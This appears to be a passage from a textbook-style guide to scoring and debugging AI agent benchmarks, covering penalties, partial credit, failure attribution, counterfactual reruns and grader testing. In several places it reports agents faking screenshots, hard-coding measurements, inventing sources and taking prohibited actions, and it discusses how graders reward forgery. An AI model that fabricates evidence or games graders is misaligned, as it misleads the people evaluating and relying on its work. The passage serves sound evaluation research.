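Dependence raises a practical question when an early failure makes later checks impossible. Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *SaaSBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 business web applications from scratch, and tested the results with 5,370 checks linked by 6,167 dependencies. If an application doesn't start, there is nothing to log in to, so the software skips the login check and every check that needs a logged-in user. The score for an application is

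$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_v s_v}{\sum_v M_v}$$

where $s_v$ is the number of points the agent earned on check $v$ and $M_v$ the number available. A check skipped because of an earlier failure earns nothing, but its points stay in the denominator. If a check needs a language-model judge and the judge's service is down, the check leaves both sums.

The distinction is sensible. If skipped checks were dropped from the denominator, an agent whose application broke early would be scored only on the few easy checks that ran, and might beat an agent that got much further. A judge outage isn't the agent's fault, so it shouldn't lower the agent's score.

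A skipped check loses exactly as many points as a failed one, so skipping does not stop the score from penalizing a basic error repeatedly, although Ren and colleagues describe that as its purpose. The separate label does help with diagnosis, because it points back to the first failure. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, was 20.68%. Of the 480 parts of the applications that the researchers examined, 95.6% had failed because the software never ran stably or was structurally incomplete. The totals therefore probably reflect agents' ability to set up a working system more than the features they built on top.

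When one check depends on another, the benchmark also needs to define what score on the earlier check counts as a pass. In SaaSBench, some checks give partial credit for a sequence of steps, and any score above zero counts as a pass and lets the dependent checks run. Checks on security and permissions give no partial credit.

Leaving out a check during an outage can hide a fault. If the judge were unavailable for run C, the average would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 and the wrong amount in the summary would go unnoticed. Ren and colleagues log how many points each outage removed and also report a score from the program checks alone. For the lamp return, it is better to save the trace and summary and run the judge later.

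### Gates and penalties

A gate is appropriate when a failure is bad enough that no amount of good work should offset it. Yao and colleagues divide each task into three to seven modules and score it as

$$Q = g \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the agent passed every check in module $j$ and 0 otherwise. The gate $g$ falls to 0 if the agent tampers with protected resources, discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action. An ordinary error costs only the module it affects. In a task about cleaning sales data, for example, an agent that gets everything right except the report loses that module's 0.21 and scores 0.79.

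These gates inspect only the final files and records, so they miss prohibited actions that leave no evidence there. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also applies a gate to the trace. Its 114 tasks require an agent to combine mouse-and-keyboard work on a desktop with commands or code. A judge inspects the files, screenshots and actions, and a run scores 0 if the agent took a shortcut such as faking a screenshot or hard-coding a measurement. The judge must have strong evidence from the trace before it applies the gate. This is a good requirement for any gate that depends on a judge, because one mistaken verdict removes the whole score.

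A penalty allows for violations of different seriousness. Sun (2026), in *SQBench*, lists ten kinds of risk, each with a fixed penalty, and subtracts the penalties from completion:

$$\text{Performance} = \max(0,\ \text{Completion} - \text{Risk Penalty})$$

The penalties range from 0.2 for work that nobody could trace or reproduce to 1.0 for crossing a boundary of authorization, privacy or safety. Since completion can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1.0 works as a gate, reducing any score to 0. A refund without confirmation would presumably get this penalty, which would lower run A from 0.47 to 0.

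Smaller penalties let task completion offset a violation. In one market-research task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a report that met every functional requirement, but its source links were unverifiable or apparently made up. It scored $1.00 - 0.80 = 0.20$. An agent that completed a tenth of the same task without a penalty would score 0.10. It isn't obvious that the report with doubtful sources is twice as good, and the comparison depends entirely on the choice of 0.8. Sun acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the penalties against real harm. The size of a penalty doesn't affect the benchmark's ranking, though, because the ranking counts only "strict passes", which require a completion of 1 and no penalty.

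Of 5,940 runs by 27 model configurations, 2,348 were functionally complete, and 113 of those (4.8%) failed the strict pass because of a risk. In 92 of the 113, the agent triggered the inefficiency penalty, which covers repeated failed attempts and exceeding resource limits. The published counts suggest that each of the 113 runs triggered only one kind of risk, so without the inefficiency rule only 21 complete runs (fewer than 1%) would have failed.

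The rule matters if wasted effort uses up somebody's money or time. But a strict pass gives a slow run and a run with invented sources the same verdict, so before adopting it, a designer should decide which risks justify failing a run.

### Rewarding balance

The minimum and the geometric mean are for designers who want partial scores but don't want a strong layer to hide a weak one. In WeaveBench, the score of a run without a flagged shortcut is

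$$s = \min\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} d_i,\ d_{\text{deliv}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{deliv}}$ measures how correct the required files are and the eight $d_i$ cover matters such as tool use, efficiency, authentic evidence and following instructions. Li and colleagues chose the minimum so that good marks on the eight dimensions couldn't mask a weak deliverable.

It offers less protection against failures in the process, because the first term is an average of eight dimensions. An agent with perfect files that scores 0 for tool use and 1 on the other seven dimensions gets 0.875, which is above the benchmark's pass mark of 0.8. The eight dimensions also include the correctness and quality of the deliverables, so the two terms partly measure the same thing. A designer who wants the process to count independently should keep the deliverables out of the process score and make essential process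 requirements gates.

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric mean to combine agents' scores on three kinds of scientific work: checking data, verifying analyses and proposing hypotheses. It computes this mean separately for eight areas of the life sciences, then averages the results. GLM-5.3 scored only 3.5 out of 100 for verifying analyses of CRISPR gene-editing screens. If an agent had that score and 80 on each of the other two kinds of work, its ordinary average would be 54.5, its geometric mean about 28 and its minimum 3.5. The geometric mean gives some credit for the two strong scores, but penalizes the weak one more than the ordinary average does.

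The three kinds of work were tested on separate tasks, so a high geometric mean shows that an agent is balanced within a field. It isn't the probability that the agent could take one project from raw data to a sound hypothesis.

The choice of a pass mark can be as arbitrary as the choice of a rule. Huang and colleagues deal with this by not choosing one. They plot the share of areas in which an agent's three scores all exceed a threshold, for every threshold from 0 to 100, and state that the thresholds are "not validated scientific pass marks". The same can be done for the four lamp runs by varying the rubric's pass mark while still requiring full marks in the other layers:

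| Rubric pass mark | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | C and D |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | D |
| Above 0.8 | None |

With these weights, a pass mark of 0.8 accepts a summary that omits the card and rejects one that omits the item. The shop can judge whether those two outcomes are right more easily than it can judge the number 0.8.

Weights should be tested in a similar way. Sun's main ranking gives 60% of the weight to one of three groups of tasks. Kimi K3 stayed first under four alternative weightings, but the order of the middle-ranked models changed, as did one or two places in the top ten. Readers can therefore have some confidence in the first place and much less in the difference between, say, ninth and eleventh.

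### All or nothing

The main objection to requiring a run to pass every check is that this discards information. Runs B and C both fail, though in one the agent gave away $25 and the other needs only a single correction. The loss is worst on difficult tasks. The best partial score on SaaSBench was 20.68%, so few if any of its applications can have been complete, and an all-or-nothing score would probably give almost every agent zero. A developer couldn't tell which agent was closest to working, or whether a recent change had helped.

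Whether partly correct work is usable depends on who receives it, so the usual objection to partial credit, that it rewards work nobody can use, is only sometimes right. On the 274 tasks in Harness-Bench that don't involve images, 50.81% of runs scored at least 0.8, but only 26.22% received full credit. One task required the agent to apply a company's expense policy to several cases and cite every relevant rule. Of 70 runs, 64 got the main rulings right, but 21 of those 64 failed to cite a required exception for one of the cases. An accountant could add the missing reference in a minute, while an automated system that relied on the citations might handle the case wrongly.

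The two kinds of score can also lead to different choices. In WeaveBench, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of tasks in the harness OpenClaw and 28.1% in Hermes, but its average score was higher in Hermes (0.516 against 0.482). OpenClaw would look better unless the user planned to finish the agent's work by hand.

Yao and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested whether choosing a separate harness for each model was better than using one for all. They chose the harnesses on some tasks and measured the effect on others. The share of runs with full credit rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, while the average score hardly changed. A team that looked only at averages would have seen little benefit from matching harnesses to models.

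Another argument for partial credit is that it can reward honesty. The agents in WeaveBench had instructions not to fabricate evidence, and could openly skip a file they couldn't produce. Even so, shortcuts such as fake images and invented measurements accounted for 35.2% of the failures by three leading models. Li and colleagues recommend giving an honest omission a separate score, higher than that of a plausible forgery. The benchmark's scores can't have taught the agents to cheat during these runs. But if a developer used an all-or-nothing score as a training reward, an agent that admitted a gap would always get zero, while one that forged the evidence would get full marks whenever the grader missed the forgery.

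The shop should keep both numbers and use them for different decisions. With the state, process and semantic checks as gates, two of the four runs pass. Those two have an average rubric score of 0.7, and one of them also meets the pass mark of 0.8. The shop should use the final count, one run in four, to decide whether the agent can work unsupervised. The 0.7 average helps whoever is improving the summaries, but it should always appear beside the number of runs that passed the gates. Otherwise, an agent that failed the gates on all its difficult cases would get a flattering average based only on the easy ones.

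## Finding the stage at which a run failed

A failing verdict doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Suppose an agent opens order 1042, then verifies the customer's identity, checks that the lamp is eligible, gets a yes to a $40 refund, and refunds $65. There are three different questions to ask about this run:

| Question | Answer for this run | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers failed? | Process and state | The grader's verdicts |
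| Where did the run first go wrong? | At lookup, when the agent opened the order too early | Checks tied to individual steps |
| Which error caused the wrong refund? | Probably the refund call itself | A rerun from a corrected step |

Every check belongs to a layer, so a failed check shows which layer failed. The grader can identify the stage at which the run failed only if some checks apply to intermediate steps. The identity rule is one such check, because the trace shows when the agent opened the order. The state check runs once, at the end, so it can't show when the records went wrong unless a program also compares them after each tool call.

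The third question is harder to answer. The early opening came first, but it probably didn't affect the refund amount. To check, the evaluator would have to restore the shop, make the agent verify the customer first, and see whether it still refunds $65.

### The order of the checks changes the diagnosis

Suppose an agent attempts the lamp return 100 times, and the evaluator records each failed run under the first layer it fails. If the evaluator checks state, process, rubric and semantic assertions in that order, it records 30 state failures, 30 process failures, 10 rubric failures and 3 semantic failures, and 27 runs pass. But 15 of the 30 runs that failed the state check also broke a process rule. If the evaluator checks process before state, it records 45 process failures and 15 state failures, while the rubric and semantic counts stay the same.

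The agent did the same things in both cases. Wrong refunds and broken procedures look equally common with the first order, but broken procedures look three times as common as wrong refunds with the second. A team might spend its time differently depending on which counts it saw.

Reporting three numbers for each layer is therefore better. The table adds the invented detail that the rubric and semantic checks also failed in some runs that had failed an earlier layer.

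| Layer | First failures, state first | First failures, process first | Failures overall | Failure rate among runs that reached it, state first | The same, process first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |
| Process | 30 | 45 | 45 | 30 of 70 (43%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Rubric | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Semantic | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

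The overall rate doesn't depend on the order of the checks, but the evaluator can compute it only by applying every check to every run, including runs that have already failed. Yu and colleagues did this for CXBench, so they could report how many false passes the judge caught, how many the rules caught, and how many both caught.

The failure rate among runs that reached a check corrects for the fact that fewer runs reach later checks. The rubric had 10 first failures and the process had 30, but only 40 runs reached the rubric, so a quarter of them failed there. This rate can still be biased, because the runs that reach a late check have passed the earlier ones and may be the easier runs.

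### Stages with a natural order

The four layers can be applied in any order, but some workflows have stages that must happen in sequence. A service must build before it can start, and start before it can answer requests. Ding and colleagues use this sequence in FDE-Bench, where agents write the files used to deploy a system. The grader first checks that the files build, then that the services become ready and stay ready. If both checks pass, it tests behavior by sending requests, and conformance by checking requirements such as the number of copies of each service and the absence of plaintext passwords.

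Seven models attempted 136 tasks each, and 313 of the 952 runs failed. The published counts also give the failure rate at each stage:

| Stage | Runs that had passed everything above | First failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |
| Readiness | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
| Behavior | 790 | 97 | 12.3% |
| Conformance | 693 | 54 | 7.8% |

Readiness, the stage Ding and colleagues emphasize, has the most failures only because more runs reached it. Runs that reached the behavior checks were just as likely to fail them. The last two stages, behavior and conformance, also have the same problem as the lamp table. Both are checked once the services are ready, and a run that fails both is counted only under behavior, so more than 54 runs may have failed conformance.

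The breakdown is most useful for comparing models. Claude-Sonnet-5 failed most often at conformance, so it might benefit from rereading the specification before submitting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed most often at behavior and might benefit from testing its services more. GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved 95 tasks and failed 41, but their failed runs ended differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hit a step or time limit in 22 of its failed runs, while GPT-5.6-Terra hit none in its failed runs. Raising the limits could therefore help only DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

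An agent can pass a stage because that part of the system already worked. About half of the tasks start from a broken but partly working deployment that the agent has to repair. Submitting those files unchanged earned an average score of 0.418 out of 1, compared with 0.004 on tasks where the agent had to write the configuration itself. Scoring an agent that does nothing shows how much of the apparent progress comes from the starting files.

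### Checking the intermediate files

Stage checks can also be too easy. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on structural engineering tasks, such as turning a request to analyze a steel frame into a computable model, a solver run and a report. Its benchmark checks the intermediate files as well as the final one. One assertion checks only that a model exists, so a wrong model can pass it. A stricter one matches the model's members, supports and loads one-to-one with a reference model, and another compares the computed forces and movements with reference results. A run succeeds only if it passes every assertion its scenario requires.

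Nine LLMs attempted 50 standard scenarios three times each. With only general guidance on structures, they produced a model in 87.0% of the 1,350 runs, but the model was correct in only 25.0%, and 22.0% of runs succeeded from start to finish. The largest drop, 62 percentage points, was between producing a model and producing the correct one. Agents that built correct models but then failed to run the solver could have had the same 22.0% pass rate, but they would have needed a different fix.

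With specialized guidance and validation, the model was correct in 84.1% of runs, and 82.9% of runs succeeded. Success rose along with the quality of the models, which fits the diagnosis. But the two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of help mattered.

The summary stage of the lamp return can mislead an evaluator in a similar way. Nearly every run would pass a check that the summary file exists, so the evaluator might conclude that the agent has no trouble with summaries.

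### Stages that leave no file

Some stages happen mostly in the agent's reasoning. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs to recover a hidden string called a flag. It divides the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. For each stage, an automated checker examines the agent's tool calls and returns "confirm", "deny" or "abstain". It can confirm that the agent submitted the right flag, because submitting it is all that the stage requires. It can deny that the agent examined the compiled program's structure if the agent never used a tool that could show it. It abstains on whether the agent understood the algorithm.

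A judge decides only the stages on which the scoring program abstained. It isn't given the run's outcome, because seeing that the agent found the flag could lead it to credit the agent with understanding the target program. It also has to quote the trace for every stage it credits. One of the researchers labeled 15 runs by hand and agreed with all 60 of the scoring programs' verdicts and 53 of the judge's 60. The judge was too strict in six of the seven disagreements, so agents' scores on the stages it decides are probably a little too low.

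The results are summarized as coverage, the share of stages the agent reached, and depth, the number of stages it reached in an unbroken sequence from the start. If an agent does everything in the lamp return except check eligibility, it covers five of the six stages but has a depth of only one. High coverage with low depth means the agent skipped an early stage and carried on.

Among the nine models, GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest solve rate (44.7%) but the highest coverage (62.1%), so it often got far without finishing. On the harder set of challenges, failed runs reached the early stages about as often as successful ones, or more often. Successful runs did better at recognizing the algorithm, which 76% of them did, compared with 46% of failed runs.

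On the easier set, the pattern was reversed, and failed runs recognized the algorithm more often than successful ones (95% against 77%), because many successful agents took shortcuts. Some may have remembered the flag, since Claude Opus 4.7 could recite 7.4% of these flags from the challenge descriptions alone. A missed stage is therefore poor evidence of why a run failed unless successful runs usually reach that stage.

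Benkraouda and colleagues then tested whether runs failed because the agents ran out of resources. About half of all failed runs had used up their budget. But raising the limit from $3 to $5 per challenge turned only 14% of Claude Opus 4.7's budget failures and 10% of GPT-5's into successes, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try at $3. Most of the runs that used up their budget therefore failed for other reasons.

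### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A grader doesn't need a list of required stages if it has successful runs of the same task for comparison. However, it is hard to tell when two agents are at the same point, because one may click through a menu while the other types a search. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) solves this for web agents with ten websites whose pages are rendered from an explicit model of the site's state. The agent clicks and types as usual, while the software records what each action meant, such as searching, filtering, opening an item's page or completing the purchase. This method, called semantic state tracking, needs no human labels.

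Each of the 1,800 tasks has one correct item, often among lookalikes that differ only on their own pages. The researchers could therefore separate finding the right item from acting on it correctly once found. Three small agents had almost the same success rates:

| Agent | Success | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
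| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |

UI-TARS is the best of the three at searching and the worst at finishing, and GUI-Owl is the reverse. For all three, more runs fail during the search than after it, so a developer should probably work on the search first.

Chung and colleagues locate the error by comparing a successful and a failed run of the same task and finding the last state the two runs share. After that state, the failed agent may take a wrong branch, finish too early, or continue after it should have finished. For most agents, the typical wrong branch was opening the wrong item's page. The point where the runs diverge is a good place to look for the cause of the failure, but it is not proof of the cause, because the agent might still have recovered by another route.

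*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) compares each run with several successful ones instead of just one. It studies coding agents on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A program labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so opening a test file counts as exploration before the agent has edited anything and may count as verification afterwards. The program merges successful runs of the task into a branching map of known good routes. It scores every run on how much of a known route the run covers, whether the run moves forward through the stages, and how much work is wasted.

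Of 1,136 runs that passed the tests, 10.7% scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them "lucky passes". These made up 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes, 18.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Ranking the models by the quality of their successful runs instead of their pass rates moved some of them by as many as five places.

The term "lucky pass" is a bit unfair to some of these runs. In 15 of the 122, the agent took an unusual but valid approach, so the label is a milder form of the old problem of scoring runs by how closely they match a reference. Another 41 were partial fixes that the tests failed to catch, so they reflect flaws in the tests as much as in the agent. The clearest cases of luck are the 42 in which the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked, which matters if each attempt costs money or can't be undone.

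In the same comparison, about 55% of the failed runs stayed fairly close to a known good route, which suggests a local mistake in an otherwise reasonable attempt. Sahoo and colleagues think these runs could have been saved, but testing that would require correcting the mistake and running the agent again.

### How often judges name the right step

Finding the mistake in a long trace is slow, so researchers have tried giving the task, called failure attribution, to a judge. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the answer as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Judges are often tested on Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people marked the decisive step. According to *DeFA* (2026), judges that went through these runs step by step named the exact step 22% to 27% of the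 time. They came within three steps about 60% of the time, which may be good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is fine. The researchers also asked models several times and kept all the answers, which matched the range of expert opinion well. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made judges look worse than they are. That seems partly right, but experts can also disagree because one of them is wrong, and a developer given a list of plausible steps must still choose among them.

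Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a successor from 2026, exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects one error, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. But an injected error can be recognizable even without its context. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all by an agent for a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A simple word-counting classifier found it every time, even though it looked at each step in isolation.

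Models trained on such labels can also learn to find where the agent's written reasoning ends instead of finding the error, because in these runs the reasoning stops at the injected error. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. The untrained judges lost at most nine points.

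Errors that agents make on their own gave different results. On another benchmark, which mixes both kinds, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier each found the first faulty turn in 50.3% of failures, but they did well on different kinds:

| Kind of error | Failures | Found by the word classifier | Found by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 108 | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural | 55 | 20.0% | 54.5% |

The tie depends entirely on the mix of errors, about two thirds of which are injected. The injected and natural errors also come partly from different kinds of task, so the origin of the error may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone choosing a judge to debug real runs should test it on natural failures, preferably from their own agent.

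Judges may be more reliable on the coarser question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run code and tests agreed well with people about which was at fault in software tasks (kappa of 0.833). Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes.

### Rerunning from a corrected step

Even a perfect match with expert labels would only show that the judge agrees with the experts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished trace can't separate an error that caused the failure from one that merely occurred in the same run. They say a claim about the cause should be based on an experiment in which the evaluator restores the run to an earlier point, changes only the suspected factor and lets the agent continue. *DoVer* (2025) applies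 this approach to debugging by testing each theory about a failure with an intervention. It also reports that adding the necessary checkpoints to existing agent systems took considerable engineering effort.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use such experiments to score judges. Their tasks resemble the lamp return. In one family, an agent in a retailer's back office has to find the current compensation policy, deduct earlier refunds and pay the customer the right amount. After a failed run, a judge reads the whole trace and names one step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's own action $a_t$, and the score is the difference in success rates:

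$$\text{score} = \bar{Y}(t, a') - \bar{Y}(t, a_t)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the five continuations that succeed. The second term is a control that removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on another try.

For the run at the start of this section, an evaluator interested only in the refund could test both suspected errors. Suppose the refund is correct in one of five continuations whether the agent verifies the customer first or repeats its original action. The score is then zero, so the early opening probably didn't affect the refund. If replacing the $65 refund with a $40 one raises the success rate from one in five to four in five, the score is 60 percentage points.

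The best of 13 judges, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps. No difference between the judges was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking isn't reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any judge. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work in which always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. In their own test, forcing a strong judge to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

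A successful repair shows where the run could have been saved, which isn't always where it went wrong. If the agent mistakenly chose the kettle at lookup, replacing its later $25 refund with a $40 refund for the lamp might rescue the run. The judge would then get full credit for naming the refund stage, although the developer should fix the lookup. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit. One remedy is to test corrections at several steps and look for the earliest one that helps.

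### When a rerun misleads

The placebo matters because agents often succeed on a second try. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) restored failed runs to just before a local error and continued them with and without a correction. On one set of math problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without the correction and 49.4% succeeded with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the comparison, the correction would have seemed to fix nearly half of the runs.

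Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven settings, by 23 to 46 percentage points. But a stronger model may have put more into some corrections than was needed to fix one mistake, and on exam questions that could give away the answer. Canale and Soulis limit this risk by allowing only a single action and deleting any explanatory text from it.

The restored environment also has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued each one with a fixed program instead of a model. The saved copies were identical and behaved the same as each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the position of the random number generator, so different calls failed after the restart. Saving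 that position removed every difference.

Neither comparing the copies with each other nor checking the final grades, which were all the same, would have revealed the fault. An evaluator should therefore restore an unmodified run and compare it step by step with the original before trusting any repair. Otherwise, if the shop's simulated payment service sometimes times out, a "repaired" refund might succeed only because the timeout didn't recur.

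### Errors that heal and errors that accumulate

Many errors have no effect on the result. Huang and colleagues used a judge to look for local errors in 1,828 runs by teams of agents, and it found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Some agents noticed their own mistakes, others worked around them, and sometimes a coordinating agent intervened. The first error in a failed run is therefore weak evidence of where the run failed until the evaluator knows whether the agent recovered from it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) similarly does not count a first exploratory attempt as an error when labeling failed runs.

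Other failures have several causes. The same paper marks a set of contributing steps in each run, since one label can't describe a failure that built up gradually. Testing single-step repairs can also miss these causes. If the agent picks the wrong item and later misreads the refund policy, correcting either mistake alone may leave the refund wrong, and an evaluator who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither contributed.

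Errors can also pass from one task to the next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a clean copy, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes.

Testing stages separately can therefore make an agent look far more reliable than it is. If an agent passes each of the six stages of the lamp return 90% of the time from a correct starting point, multiplying the rates gives a predicted completion rate of $0.9^6$, or about 53%. The real rate could be lower if a poor lookup makes every later stage harder, or higher if the agent notices the wrong item when it asks for confirmation. The shop has to run the whole return to measure the real rate. It can then start some runs from a correct intermediate state, such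 as an order already opened and checked. If the refund stage works much better from there than in full runs, the developer should check the output of the earlier stages before changing how the agent makes refunds.

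## Testing the grader before trusting its scores

If an agent passes 60% of its attempts at the lamp return, the grader may have rejected some good runs or accepted some bad ones. An evaluator can check for both errors by giving the grader runs whose correct verdict is already known. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a list of 43 questions for people who build or assess agent benchmarks, includes several such tests. The table lists six of them in a suggested order, starting with those that take the least work.

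| Test | In the lamp return | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | Grade the designer's own correct run | A check that is too strict, or a broken environment |
| An agent that does nothing fails | End the conversation at once | Checks that hold vacuously, or an expected result identical to the starting state |
| A different correct solution passes | Ask for confirmation before checking eligibility, and add a note to the order | A grader tied to one way of doing the task |
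| Each planted violation fails the check meant to catch it, and only that one | Refund before the customer confirms | A missing check, or one that measures something else |
| The grader gives the same verdict twice | Grade one saved run repeatedly | Leftover state, timing problems or an inconsistent judge |
| Experts agree with the judge | Have returns staff grade saved runs without seeing the judge's verdicts | An unclear criterion, or a judge that misreads it |

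### Runs whose verdict is already known

The first two tests use little enough compute to run on every task whenever the grader changes. The checklist asks benchmark designers for an "oracle solver" that solves every task automatically, and for the scores of trivial agents such as one that does nothing. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report both in *DMAIC-Bench*. Their agents analyze data from industrial quality projects and must stop or change course when the data fail a prerequisite. On all 109 tasks, the reference solution scores 1.000 and the do-nothing agent scores 0.000. The researchers point out that these results can't rule out that the task generator and the scorer misapply the same rule, because the two would then agree.

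*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading error in τ²-Bench. A customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the others. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the expected state and gave the right total, $708. The grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. A reference solution containing the same wrong total would have passed, so someone had to work out the answer again to find the mistake.

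In another task from the same benchmark, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a person without calling the return tool. The grader passed the run because no criterion required a return and the database was unchanged, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault in three SWE-bench tasks. The grader gave full credit when it had counted no tests, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

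When the correct response is to refuse a request, such as returning a lamp past its return date, an agent that does nothing still leaves the correct records. It fails only if the grader also requires it to check eligibility and give the customer an explanation.

Grading a correct solution that the grader's author didn't have in mind tests whether the grader accepts good work of other kinds. MultiVerse found its over-strict assertions by comparing their results with a judge's on thousands of attempts. Writing and grading three or four varied correct solutions could catch some of the same faults before any agent has run.

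### Planting violations

A planted violation is most informative if it starts from a run that passes and changes one thing.

| Planted change | Check that should fail |
|---|---|
| The agent also changes the customer's phone number | State check |
| The agent opens the order before verifying identity | Identity rule |
| The agent refunds the lamp before the customer confirms | Confirmation rule |
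| The summary gives the refund as $45 | Rubric criterion on the amount |
| The agent adds "so you'll have it by Friday" | Assertion about promised dates |

If no check fails, the grader has a gap. If the wrong check fails, the overall verdict may still be right, but a developer who reads the layer scores will look for the fault in the wrong place.

One check can also hide a fault in another. Suppose a program rejects any summary that doesn't contain "40" before the judge reads it. The program will probably catch the summary with the planted $45 error, so that error doesn't test the judge. A summary that mentions the lamp's $40 price but gives the refund as $45 would pass the program's check and test the judge.

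Yin and colleagues also used mutation testing. They altered one check in a grader, for instance by making it accept everything, and looked at whether the grader's verdict changed on any test case. If no verdict changes, the test cases don't exercise that check. They report that their test cases exposed all 1,410 altered graders across 222 tasks, though in some tasks another check hid the effect until they altered that one too.

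Passing these tests proves less than it may seem to. Suppose the grader rejects all 30 planted violations. If it accepted a share $r$ of such violations, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 30 would be $(1-r)^{30}$. That chance falls to 5% only when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

so a perfect result is still compatible with a grader that accepts nearly one violation in ten. It takes about 300 plants without an acceptance to bring this limit down to 1%.

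The calculation also assumes that the planted violations are a random sample of those that agents commit. They rarely are, because the person who invents them often wrote the checks too and may have overlooked the same things in both. Adding violations found in real traces helps.

### Grading the same run twice

To test consistency, the evaluator saves a run, resets the environment and grades the run again. Program checks usually give the same verdict, but not always. Yin and colleagues dropped one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because its grader both accepted and rejected the same submission.

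Repeating a whole evaluation answers a different question, because the agent's behavior changes as well. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use scored by a judge, 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. For comparison, if every task were an independent coin toss with a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be

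$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7\text{ points}$$

The real scores varied at least that much. This is surprising for a fixed set of tasks, since some are presumably easy for the agent and others hard.

Part of the variation may come from the grader, which uses a language model to write new criteria each time it grades a task and a judge to apply them. The reruns can't show how large that part is, but an evaluator could measure it by grading one set of saved traces repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new criteria each time.

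Another useful test is to regrade the same traces with a different judge. Yu and colleagues regraded 720 CXBench traces with gpt-6-astra instead of gpt-5.6-sol, and the process verdicts agreed on 92.2% of traces. The overall share of runs passing both outcome and process rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, but glm-5.1's share rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, so a stable average can hide a large change for a single agent.

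### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so the last test compares its verdicts with human verdicts. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, an expert read 120 traces from one agent and decided whether the agent had followed the required process in each.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: pass | 23 | 4 |
| Expert: fail | 10 | 83 |

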